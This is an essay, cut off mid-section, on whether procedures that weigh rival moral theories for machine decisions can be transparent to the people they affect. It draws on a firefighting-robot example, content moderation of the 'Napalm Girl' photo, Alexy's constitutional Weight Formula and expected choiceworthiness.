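# Whether procedures for weighing moral theories can be transparent to the people they affect

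## Moral theories, weights and four tests of transparency

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one that does most for overall well-being, counting everyone's equally. Under a deontological, or duty-based, theory, rules forbid some acts and require others, often regardless of the consequences. Such theories conflict on many questions, and there is no settled answer as to which is correct. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed procedures that give each theory a weight and combine their verdicts into a single decision. Critics complain that using weights hides a moral judgement from the people it affects, while defenders reply that a judgement written down as a number is easier to check than an unstated one. Assessing these claims requires knowing what the weights represent and what would make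 such a procedure transparent to the people affected.

### One decision, two theories

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot called FROBO in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. Two rooms are on fire, and the robot can deal with only one. The right-hand room holds an unconscious patient, who will die if the robot goes elsewhere. The left-hand room holds a large stock of insulin. The country can hardly replace it while the blockade lasts, and many diabetics may die without it.

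The deontology in this example consists of one rule: fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger. That points to the patient. The utilitarian calculation, on the robot's forecast that the blockade will hold, points to the insulin. Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism a weight of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, and they put a number on how strongly each theory favours each room. Multiply and add, and the result is this:

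| | Weight | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.6 | 1.2 |

So the robot goes to the patient, even though the theory that favours the insulin has the heavier weight. If the score of 3 had been 1.5, the rooms would have tied, and if it had been any lower, the robot would have saved the insulin. Szabo and Modgil deliberately leave open how to arrive at such scores. They note only that the stakes can differ between theories, so that an absolute ban on torture, for instance, may carry a negative score ten times larger than any the consequences would justify.

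Most of the vocabulary here comes from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). A *credence* is a degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1. *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a theory, and it can only sometimes be written as a number. *Moral uncertainty* is not knowing which theory is correct, and a person can have it even when they know all the facts. The book's example is Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant dinner or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do either way, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. FROBO's predicament involves both factual and moral uncertainty. Whether the blockade will last is a question of fact, but even with a perfect forecast, the robot's makers would not know whether it may leave a person to burn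 for the sake of a larger number elsewhere.

A *balancing procedure* is any explicit rule that turns the theories' verdicts and weights into one decision. Philosophers call this a "metanormative theory". The rule in the table is to choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of the theories' scores for it, each multiplied by the credence in that theory.

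### Ways of combining verdicts

Addition is only one such rule. The simplest alternative is to follow the most likely theory and ignore the rest. Another is a vote, which ranks the options under each theory and weights each ranking by the credence in that theory. In a moral parliament, delegates represent the theories in those same proportions and may bargain, giving way on one issue to win on another. A further approach examines how the reasons for and against each option counter one another, without calculating a total. Szabo and Modgil suggest structured dialogue and argumentation of this kind as a way to avoid the limits of addition.

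The choice between these rules can matter as much as the weights do. MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge, Julia, who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent of murder. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can find him guilty, call a retrial, or acquit. Her credences are 35% in a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options in that order, 34% in a common-sense morality that puts the retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in a deontological theory that puts acquittal first, the retrial second and conviction last. If Julia follows the theory she finds most likely, she convicts Smith. If she compares the options in pairs, she calls a retrial, which beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. She can't add scores, because the theories in this example supply only rankings. Smith couldn't predict the verdict from her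 credences alone, because he would also need to know which rule she uses.

Few philosophers now defend the likeliest-theory rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* records that Johan Gustafsson, who had argued for a version of it with Olle Torpman in 2014, gave it up in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some available alternative according to every theory the person finds at all credible. A more intuitive objection is that the rule ignores stakes. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory on which an act is slightly better than the alternative, and 49% in a theory on which it is an atrocity. Most people would not do the act, and adding the theories' scores, weighted by credence, gives the same answer. But the scores can be added only after somebody has rescaled them to a common scale (*normalisation*),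 and there is no agreed way to do that.

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and others defend a more radical position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her evidence about the facts, not on her credences in moral theories. If they are right, a published list of credences may explain how a decision was made but could never justify it. Many in the field find this hard to accept, since people have to act on some view while the true principles remain in dispute.

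Software designers can even let the model choose the rule. *MET* (2026), a work on moral reasoning in language models, includes a prompt that has a model select the grounds for judging a given situation. The options for handling moral uncertainty include reasoning within one framework, comparing several without a common measure, taking the most probable answer, maximising expected value, and picking whatever leads to the least harmful outcome. An outsider would have to know which option the model picked in her case before she could learn anything from the weights.

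### What a published weight means

Szabo and Modgil use the 0.6 that FROBO gives to utilitarianism to represent the share of a population that wants decisions made on utilitarian grounds. They add in a footnote that such numbers may also express one individual's confidence in a theory. The multiplication is the same on either reading, but the claims are quite different. A country can split 60 to 40 even if every citizen is certain of their own view. A survey could also show that the population share is really 0.45, but it could not correct a hospital director's confidence in utilitarianism in the same way. She ought to revise her confidence, if at all, in the light of moral argument, though other people's disagreement may be one reason to revise it.

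Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, imagines an all-purpose decision-making system whose decisions affect people who disagree about morality. She divides the proposals for handling that disagreement more finely, into three kinds. Moral solutions apply a theory or a set of principles and largely ignore who believes what. Compromise solutions use people's conflicting views to reach a fair settlement, for instance by voting. Epistemic solutions treat those views as evidence about which moral claims are true.

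One of her cases shows why this matters. Emma thinks that she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they are not. A system with an epistemic solution might respond to their disagreement by giving each view a probability of 0.5. It might then tell them to donate, "just to be safe", because failing in a real obligation would be very bad and giving the money away unnecessarily would be only mildly bad. Fred loses outright, but on this approach that is no objection, because his opinion was used as evidence about what he owes. In a compromise, the 0.5 would be Fred's share in the decision. Losing outright would then begin to look unfair, and he might reasonably ask why they couldn't donate half. In a moral solution, a 0.5 could only be part of the theory itself, perhaps a principle that two values count equally. Fred would have to argue about ethics to dispute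 it, since nobody's opinion went into it.

People also cannot tell which kind of weight they are dealing with by watching what the system does. Robinson gives the example of someone who thinks food should be both healthy and delicious. That person will choose much the same dinners as someone who thinks only one of the two matters but isn't sure which. Likewise, a procedure that balances several real values and one that hedges between rival theories may produce identical decisions. So the publisher of a weight has to say what it stands for, or readers cannot know what would make it wrong.

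FROBO's weights get harder to interpret as Szabo and Modgil develop the example. They mainly argue that weights should respond to circumstances. The robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable, which weakens the utilitarian case for the left room. They express this as a factor of 0.1 and offer two formulas for applying it. One multiplies the original weight by the factor, and the other takes the smaller of the two. Both then rescale the weights to sum to 1. For the left room, utilitarianism drops from 0.6 to about 0.13 under the first formula and to 0.2 under the second. For the right room, where the robot can predict the outcome well enough, it stays at 0.6. The idea is sensible, and the robot still goes to the patient. But the 0.2 is now a population share reduced to account for poor forecasting, so it is neither an actual share of the population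 nor anyone's confidence in utilitarianism. A diabetic who read "utilitarianism: 0.2" in the hospital's report could easily mistake it for a fact about her fellow citizens.

Robinson does not think any of the three solutions is best in every case, though she finds moral solutions the weakest. She concludes that designers should compare the moral risks. Whatever they choose, they will have to settle some contentious questions without full agreement or certainty: how to elicit people's views, what counts as moral evidence, and how to aggregate. She calls these "morally risky design choices". Designers make them before setting any weights, and a table of weights does not show them.

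### The people affected and the four tests

Robinson uses the term "decision subjects" for everyone whom a decision affects in a morally significant way. They include the traveller whom a system admits to a country, the friend of someone hurt in a crash, and people whose economic situation shifts slightly because a system trades in the stock market. They can include the designer. Someone is one of the *people affected* if the decision affects her interests, whether or not she chose the procedure, uses it, or has heard of it. In the hospital, the users are the fire crew who send the robot in, the designers set the scores, and an auditor might inspect the software afterwards. The people affected are the patient, who is unconscious, and an unknown number of diabetics, some of whom may never learn that a robot made a choice about their medicine.

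Much writing on transparency is about transparency to users, designers or auditors. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), on moral criteria for systems built on language models, argues that full transparency is infeasible for such systems and calls for partial transparency, such as a visible chain of reasoning. It also mentions public trust, but the concrete uses it lists are for developers and regulators, who could find "moral bugs", refine training data and audit behaviour. Developers and regulators have access, training and time, so what helps them may be useless to a person the system affects, such as a diabetic.

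Transparency can be split into four tests. *Disclosure* requires publishing the rule, the weights and the inputs. *Traceability* requires that someone, possibly an expert, can follow how those inputs produced a particular decision. *Intelligibility* requires that an affected person can understand the moral reasons for the decision. *Contestability* requires that an affected person can identify what to dispute and have the dispute heard.

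A procedure can pass some of these tests and fail others. The scoring guide in *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, has one item for whether an answer assigns weights or priorities to the moral considerations and another for whether it explains why each consideration matters, so an answer could earn the first mark and miss the second. Conversely, an explanation can be intelligible without being traceable. *Black Box Deployed* uses the phrase "sound confabulation" for an explanation that is coherent and ethically well reasoned but may not reflect the process that produced the output.

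Suppose the hospital publishes everything about FROBO: the rule, the 0.6 and 0.4, the factor of 0.1, the formula and all four scores. The procedure then passes the disclosure test. It also passes the traceability test, because anyone can use those figures to calculate 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right. Then the daughter of a diabetic who died for lack of insulin asks why the robot let the stock burn. The published answer is that 0.4 times 3 is more than 0.2 times 1, which gives her no moral reason. A moral reason might have been that the patient was certain to die, while the danger to the diabetics rested on a shaky guess about the blockade, and that a rescuer should not abandon a person in front of it because of such a guess. She could understand that reason even if she rejected it. But she cannot tell from the figures whether the 3 was chosen for that reason or because an engineer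 simply wanted the robot to favour people over supplies.

A variant of the example does even worse on intelligibility. Szabo and Modgil replace deontology with two-level utilitarianism, in which agents normally follow rules and calculate consequences only when the rules give no answer. Both theories now score the insulin above the patient, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. But the adjusted weights differ between the rooms (0.6 and 0.4 on the left, 0.13 and 0.87 on the right), so the weighted sums are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, and the robot goes to the patient. Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a relative of Simpson's paradox, the statistical effect in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. They may be right that nothing has gone wrong, but the daughter would be told that the robot saved the patient although both moral theories it used favoured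 saving the insulin.

Publication makes the decision partly contestable, because she can point to the 3 and the 0.1. To argue against the 0.1, she would need to know what the robot could have found out about the blockade in the time it had. To argue against the 0.6, she would need to know whether it came from a poll, which she could answer with a better poll, or from someone's convictions, which she could answer with a better argument. She would also need someone with the authority to change the numbers and a duty to listen to her, and the hospital can publish all its figures without appointing such a person.

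## The argument that weighting hides moral judgement, and the reply from precision

The diabetic's daughter had every figure behind FROBO's choice and still had no moral reason for it. Critics of weighting think her position is typical. Their argument, set out in steps, runs like this:

1. Whoever builds a balancing procedure makes moral choices at four points: turning each theory into scores, putting the scores on one scale, choosing the weights, and choosing the rule that combines them.
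2. Reasonable people could choose differently at each point, and a different choice can change the decision.
3. The output, which is a total for each option, shows none of these choices.
4. Whoever makes a decision owes the people affected a moral reason that they can assess.
5. So a decision-maker who hands them the output gives them a number where a reason was due.

The claims about moral choices are hard to deny. FROBO went to the patient because somebody had scored deontology's preference at 3, and Julia's verdict on Smith depended on which rule she used. The claim about the output is also true, but publishing the scores, weights and rule answers that objection. Critics therefore need a stronger claim, that a published figure shows what somebody chose but not why.

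That is true of FROBO's 3. It is less clear that weighting is to blame, since the hospital may have left out a paragraph of explanation. An engineer could write two sentences explaining each number. For the argument to count against weighting itself, critics would have to add that, in practice, people who have a total stop asking for reasons. Studying the formulas won't settle that, because it is a claim about how people behave.

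How much explanation people are owed is a question for ethics and law. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) think that computer systems advising politicians or judges in a liberal democracy must offer "more than naked numbers and probabilities", and that the systems' outputs must be justifiable at least in principle and upon request. The critics assume a stronger requirement, that everyone affected is owed a reason, including people who don't know there is anything to request.

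### A photograph, counted two ways

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, trace where moral choices enter a machine's decision. They distinguish three kinds of aggregation, which means combining several inputs into one result. Value aggregation combines the considerations for and against an option, such as dignity and historical truth. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible circumstances and across moral theories. Social aggregation combines the judgements or preferences of different people.

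Their formula for uncertainty aggregation is

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

where *a* is an option, *c* a possible set of circumstances, *v* one theory's way of valuing options, and Pr(c, v) the joint probability of those circumstances and that theory. This is expected choiceworthiness with uncertain facts included. FROBO's weighted sum has much the same form, but its weights are population shares, so the robot is doing social aggregation with the arithmetic of uncertainty.

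The main example is a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the photograph "Napalm Girl". The picture shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war, and the post is a news article about the dangers of chemical weapons. Baum and Slavkovik mark three factors as favourable or unfavourable to each option:

| | Photo of a naked child | Public domain | Historical document | Favourable marks |
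|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | neutral | − | 1 |
| Leave it up | − | + | + | 2 |

If the system counts favourable marks, leaving the post up wins by 2 to 1. Under a priority rule, each option instead gets the mark of its most decisive factor. If historical importance is decisive for removal and the child's nakedness is decisive for leaving the post up, both options get a minus, and the clear ranking becomes a tie. What the system may do also depends on a rule about permissibility. If an option needs two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permissible, but if any unfavourable mark is a veto, neither option is permissible.

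The tie depends on choosing a different decisive factor for each option. If historical importance were decisive for both, the priority rule would favour leaving the post up, and if the child's nakedness were decisive for both, it would favour removing it. So the same plus and minus signs can lead to either decision.

Baum and Slavkovik's example also leaves out a factor before the counting starts. When they first describe the case, they mention that the child in the photograph, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is a private individual who is still alive. They list "photo of a living person" as a possible factor, but not among those they go on to treat as morally relevant. It is a toy example, and they do not discuss the omission. But if the factor counted in favour of removal and against leaving the post up, the totals would be 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 2. Someone who saw only the original totals could not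 tell that the calculation had left out Kim Phúc, who is an obvious candidate for a person affected.

Much work on AI alignment asks people what they want and tries to build a system that does it, for instance by training models on people's ratings of their answers. Baum and Slavkovik reply that such social aggregation "merely relocates" the moral choices, "often opaquely", because designers still have to decide who has a say, how to measure what people think, and how to combine the results. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining preferences can meet all of a short list of attractive conditions, so designers must decide which condition to give up. They also cite Amartya Sen's idea that some matters are for the individual to decide. A person who thinks nudity intrinsically wrong may want her own phone to block nude pictures, and a setting averaged over all users would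 override her choice.

Critics of weighting can use most of this, but it doesn't support their whole case. Baum and Slavkovik worry about moral choices that get lost in learned models or ill-defined procedures, and a written table of weights is much less open to that complaint. They don't want designers to give up formal models, since they offer one themselves. They conclude that, without agreement on moral principles, the best available procedure is one that "makes its assumptions explicit, allows for scrutiny, and remains open to revision". They add that decisions should be traceable to explicit normative justifications, which requires more than publishing the weights. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't study whether the people affected by such a system could use its stated assumptions.

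### What a written rule makes possible

Defenders of precision start from this call for explicit assumptions. They say a written rule allows four things that are difficult with unstated judgement.

The first is commitment before the case arises. Baum and colleagues describe a battery-powered hospital robot that looks after three patients. It is with a patient who needs resuscitation, and it has enough power for that but not enough to reach the charging station afterwards. Other patients will probably need resuscitating later. A robot that maximises expected utility could well leave the patient and recharge. Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would object, and that people who saw a robot do this would not trust it. They propose explicit principles, ranked in advance, which forbid some actions whatever their expected utility. A patient could then know before she was admitted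 that the robot would not leave her in order to recharge. The example supports writing the rule down, but it also counts against leaving everything to a weighted sum.

A written rule also makes it easier to treat like cases alike. Two posts with the same marks get the same decision, no matter who the moderator is or how tired they are. But the cases need to be alike only in the respects that the rule records. A moderation system that doesn't record whether the person pictured is alive would treat a photograph of a living person who objects to it the same way as a photograph of someone long dead.

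Third, anybody can test the rule by changing one input. With FROBO's original scores, if the weight of utilitarianism rises from 0.6, the robot still goes to the patient until the weight reaches 0.75, where the rooms tie with scores of 0.75 each. A firefighter could say what she would have done if she had cared more about the diabetics, but no one could check whether she was right.

The same test shows which disagreements affect the decision. Suppose the daughter thinks utilitarianism deserves a weight of 0.7 and the hospital director thinks it deserves 0.5. The robot would go to the patient on either figure, so their dispute about this decision must concern the score of 3 or the forecast about the blockade. They might never have found that out without the numbers.

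A critic can accept all this and still be dissatisfied, because changing an input shows whether a decision depended on that input, but not whether it should have.

### A formula for weighing constitutional rights

Constitutional lawyers have had a similar dispute for decades. In 1958 the German Federal Constitutional Court decided the case of Lüth, who had called for a boycott of films by Veit Harlan, the most prominent film director of the Nazi period. A lower court had ordered Lüth to stop. The Constitutional Court held that judges must weigh his freedom of expression against the competing considerations, and it ruled in his favour. Such balancing has been central to the Court's work ever since.

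The legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, tries to show that such weighing has a rational structure. His "Law of Balancing" holds that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He grades both sides as light, moderate or serious and, for illustration, numbers the grades 1, 2 and 4. The full "Weight Formula" is

W = (I₁ · A₁ · R₁) / (I₂ · A₂ · R₂)

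The subscript 1 marks the principle that the measure interferes with, and 2 marks the principle that it is meant to protect. For the first principle, *I* is the grade of the interference; for the second, it is the grade of the harm that would follow without the measure. *A* is a principle's abstract weight, so life, for example, can count for more than general freedom of action. *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions: 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible, and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. If W is above 1, the first principle prevails and the measure is unconstitutional. If W is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and room for discretion.

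Alexy applies the formula to the Court's decision on cannabis. The criminal ban certainly restricts liberty, so R₁ is 1. The Court described the legislature's factual assumptions about the need for a ban as no more than "maintainable", so R₂ is ½. He treats the abstract weights as equal, and they cancel out. The Court upheld the ban, so W cannot be more than 1. The harm to public health and other collective goods can score 4 at most, and the interference with liberty therefore cannot score more than 2:

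(2 · 1) / (4 · ½) = 1

On this reconstruction, the judges must have regarded the ban as no more than a moderate interference with liberty. This is probably the strongest example in favour of precision in the legal debate, because an outsider has used a formula to recover a value judgement that the Court left unstated. Opponents of the ban now know to contest that judgement, because if the interference is serious, W comes to 2 and the ban falls.

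But the inference depends on the numbering, which the Court did not choose. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3 instead, with the rest of the formula unchanged, the harm on the other side would come to at most 3 · ½, or 1.5. A moderate interference would then give 2 / 1.5, about 1.33, which is too high. So the judges would have to have regarded a criminal ban as a *light* interference, which is a far more surprising view.

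Alexy gives a reason for doubling. He considers a finer scale of nine grades and imagines a state that imprisons someone for life for throwing a cigar stub into the street. If the grades run from 1 to 9 and the formula subtracts, the right to freedom gets a weight of 8. If the grades double at each step and the formula divides, it gets 256. He prefers the second scheme because he thinks the power of a right should grow faster than the intensity of the interference. His numbering scheme therefore contains a moral judgement, as critics of weighting would expect, but Alexy states that judgement and defends it.

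Petersen, in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, objects that multiplying and dividing require a ratio scale, on which one good can be exactly twice as valuable as another, and he doubts that constitutional values have one. Alexy concedes much of this, saying that intensities of interference can't be measured on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, that the numbers only illustrate the structure, and that the real premises are judgements such as "this is a serious interference". The objection doesn't matter when a judge compares just two grades, because any numbers that rise with the grades give the same winner. It does matter once a third quantity, such as reliability, is multiplied in, as the cannabis example shows.

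He also argues for keeping the scale crude, because people can understand "moderately serious" but not "seriously slightly moderate", and they can't justify a classification they can't understand. Few designers of balancing procedures observe this limit. FROBO's adjusted weight of 0.13, for example, has no equivalent in words.

### Habermas's objection and Alexy's answer

Jürgen Habermas rejected the balancing of rights altogether. *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (Alexy, 2003) quotes two of his objections. The first is that balancing turns rights into mere goals that compete with other goals, so the "fire wall" around them collapses. Habermas adds that judges have no rational standards for the weighing and so do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively, according to customary standards and hierarchies". The second objection is that balancing can produce a result but cannot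 justify it, because a weighing of values can only be more or less adequate to a community's way of life, not right or wrong.

Alexy answers with a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, because it might make the magazine less willing to carry on as before. It considered "born Murderer" a moderate injury at most, because the phrase belonged to a running joke in which the magazine gave people mock birth names (the Federal President was a "born Citizen"). On the three-step scale, the interference counts as 4 and the injury as at most 2, so free expression prevailed. The Court considered "cripple" humiliating and therefore a serious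 injury, which makes 4 against 4, and it found no fault with awarding damages for that word.

Alexy points out that the Court gave an argument for each grade. People may dispute whether "born Murderer" was so mild, but a judgement backed by reasons isn't arbitrary, and it can be wrong. As for the fire wall, he thinks resistance rises steeply as an interference gets worse, so hardly anything can justify the most extreme ones.

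This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the formula contributes little to it, because the reasons that justify the *Titanic* decision are in the Court's written opinion. Alexy himself says that the Weight Formula contributes nothing directly to justifying the content of its premises. Its purpose is to show which premises need justifying. That works in a court, because judges write opinions and other lawyers read them. A hospital that published only "4 against 2" would be publishing the arithmetic without the reasons that make it defensible.

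Critics within the law also say that the formula leaves judges with most of the power they had before. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, argues that a judge who uses it still sets the weights, finds the principles to weigh, interprets the text that supplies the inputs, and decides whether a constitutional right is at stake at all. Designers of a balancing procedure make moral choices at similar points. According to *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, Alexy's defence is that all judging involves discretion, not just balancing. That seems right, and it means that a formula should get credit for showing where the discretion lies, but not for removing it.

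Another objection is about who does the weighing. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* attributes to Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde the view that courts which review statutes by weighing take over the central role of the democratic process. An engineer who sets FROBO's scores has a weaker mandate than a constitutional judge.

### From principles to theories

Only part of this defence carries over from constitutional principles to moral theories. Alexy's critics say that free speech and an officer's dignity are too different to compare. Alexy replies that judges compare how important each is from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. Lawyers who disagree about what the constitution requires are still disagreeing about the same thing. He adds that the values would become incommensurable at once if lawyers gave up this common point of view and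 each claimed to be right from his own.

No constitution stands above utilitarianism and deontology to provide a common point of view for grading losses as light or serious. In FROBO, saving the patient gets a 3 by deontological standards, and saving the insulin gets a 1 by utilitarian standards. The decision-maker must therefore decide, without an answer from either theory, how much a serious loss on one matters compared with a serious loss on the other. A defender could reply that her own uncertainty supplies the common point of view, since she wants to know what to do given her doubts, but she would still have to make that comparison. So the legal defence works better for a hospital that weighs several values under one agreed code than for one that mixes rival theories.

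Other parts of the legal model do transfer to moral theories. The reliability factor serves much the same purpose as the 0.1 by which Szabo and Modgil discount the robot's forecast. A crude scale would suit moral theories at least as well as it suits constitutional rights. Designers could also copy the practice of giving a reason for each grade.

Habermas's worry about the fire wall also applies here, and is more serious. A duty-based theory may contain an absolute prohibition, which is stronger than a weighty right. Once a designer gives the prohibition a finite score, enough weight on the other side will defeat it. With the original scores, FROBO abandons the patient as soon as utilitarianism's weight passes 0.75. Steeply rising scores would make this rarer but would not rule it out. Ranked principles of the kind that Baum and colleagues propose could rule it out, but the procedure would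 then no longer be balancing in those cases.

### Whether human judgement is any clearer

The critics contrast a number with a reason, and they assume that human decision-makers give real reasons. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt this, citing evidence that people often misunderstand their own motives and invent justifications afterwards. They report that an unshaven applicant has less chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than a well-groomed one, and that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. A sentencing judge may announce how much weight she gave each factor, but how she arrived at those weights stays hidden, and higher courts rarely reopen matters of discretion. They conclude that regulators who demand more transparency from machines than from people apply a double standard.

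They also cite a well-known experiment in which people asked to push into a queue for a photocopier. Those who added "because I have to make copies" succeeded more often than those who gave no reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. If people accept such empty reasons, a spoken reason is not necessarily easier to assess than a number. However, the experiment concerned a trivial favour, and people who have lost something important may listen more carefully.

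Zerilli and colleagues are mainly concerned with deep learning, where a system derives its own weights from data. They note that older algorithms, with rules and weights set by hand, didn't have the same problem, although even simple rules could produce results that were hard to follow. Most procedures for balancing moral theories are like these older algorithms. Zerilli and colleagues also suggest that how the factors were weighed is perhaps the most useful thing a person can learn about a decision on her case. If so, publishing the weights would give people something close to what they want.

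They take their car insurance illustrations from Binns and colleagues. In one, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. This presents the one-input test as an explanation, and it is useful because she can drive less at night. The diabetic's daughter cannot act on the equivalent explanation, that a score below 1.5 for the patient would have saved the insulin.

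Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with two arguments, one of which concerns design. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system pushed the nose of the aircraft down because a faulty sensor had given it the wrong angle. The designers had made the system rely heavily on a single sensor. An explanation in terms of human reasons, such as that the system "believed" the nose was too high, leaves out this crucial fact. Designers can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, so they are more responsible for what it does and should meet a higher standard.

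The other argument concerns systems whose internal features have no meaning in ordinary language. An image classifier might recognise dogs by multiplying powers and roots of pixel values. No one can translate such a feature into a belief about dogs, so the classifier's output can be explained only technically, not in terms of reasons. This argument has little bearing on a balancing procedure with six published numbers, but the argument from design applies directly to such a procedure.

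Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, adds that human opacity is at least familiar. People's hidden processes evolved slowly and are similar from one person to the next, whereas AI systems differ widely, change fast, and may discriminate and conceal it in new ways. Hill is writing about opaque systems, but hand-written procedures also vary, and someone with a fair idea of what nurses care about has no similar idea of what is in a stranger's scoring table.

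Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. This may account for part of the double standard. If so, it is a reason to demand more explanation from judges and doctors rather than less from machines.

The argument from design seems to me the decisive one for balancing procedures, because a designer has time that a rescuer lacks. A nurse who runs to one room and not another has seconds to decide, so it would be unreasonable to expect a full account of her priorities. The engineer who typed 3 had weeks to consider typing 2 instead and could have written down her reason, so it is fair to ask her for it.

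### What each side expects to find

The two sides make different predictions about real procedures. If the critics are right, people who start from the same published weights will reach different decisions when they use different scales or rules, and readers won't be able to foresee this from the weights alone. The critics would also expect publishing more settings to help specialists more than the people affected, and they would expect those who run the procedure to mostly repeat the calculation when asked to explain a decision.

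Defenders of precision expect outsiders to use published rules to uncover commitments that nobody had acknowledged, as Alexy used his formula on the cannabis decision. They expect tests that change one input to show which figures matter, objections to focus on those figures, and those in charge to revise them when an objection is good. A fully published procedure that only its designers could dispute would be strong evidence against this view. A case in which people without training found the number that led to their being harmed, and got it changed, would be equally strong evidence against the critics.

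## Expected choiceworthiness: the same published weights, different verdicts

Arithmetic is enough to test the critics' first prediction, that people who start from the same published weights can reach different decisions if they use different scales. The natural procedure to test is expected choiceworthiness, which Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, call the most widely held of the rules on offer. For an option *a* and theories 1 to *n*, the formula is

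EC(a) = p₁ · CW₁(a) + p₂ · CW₂(a) + … + pₙ · CWₙ(a)

where p₁ is the credence in theory 1 and CW₁(a) is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory.

### Why add the scores at all

MacAskill and colleagues argue for the formula partly from cases. In one, Susan divides her credence equally between a view on which chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and a view on which it has a good deal. Of her three options, two are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The third option seems sensible, although she is certain to do something wrong if she takes it. She would never choose it if she picked one theory and followed it.

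Their other argument is that moral doubt should be treated like any other doubt. A bet that pays a dollar if the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is worth up to ten cents to someone who doesn't know the digit, even though the digit is fixed. Moral truths, if there are any, are fixed in the same way. People also often can't tell whether their doubt is moral or factual. Sophie is sure that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be about what chickens can experience, or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. Since expected value is the standard way to handle factual doubt, MacAskill and colleagues take it as the default for moral doubt too.

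This only works if the theories' scores are on one scale, and the choice of scale can change the verdict. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries who don't give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. They imagine that the same sum bought a drowning child a one-in-ten chance of rescue, and then one in a hundred. From this they estimate that keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as bad. So someone with 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and someone with less than 1% may keep the money. For anyone in between, the answer depends on the exact ratio.

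### No shared unit

Multiplying all the scores a moral theory gives its options by ten, or adding fifty to each, doesn't change how the theory ranks the options or the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, but anyone can convert between them because water freezes at a known point on both scales. Moral theories often share no such point.

MacAskill and colleagues look for a common unit in utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which differ only in that prioritarianism gives more weight to gains in well-being for people who are worse off. Both theories imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one such life might serve as the common unit. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If each woman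 is 16, saving one of them is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16, or 1, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points. If each is 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one prioritarian point equals about 17 utilitarian points. The exchange rate changes with the patients' age, so it can't be a fixed feature of the two theories.

They still think that some pairs of theories have a common scale. Where there isn't one, somebody has to impose it.

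### Range and variance

Ted Lockhart suggested what is now called range scaling. The decision-maker treats the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, so that each theory's scores run from 0 to 1. Lockhart compared this to an election, where all votes count the same however strongly the voters feel. Variance scaling instead divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average, so that every theory has the same spread.

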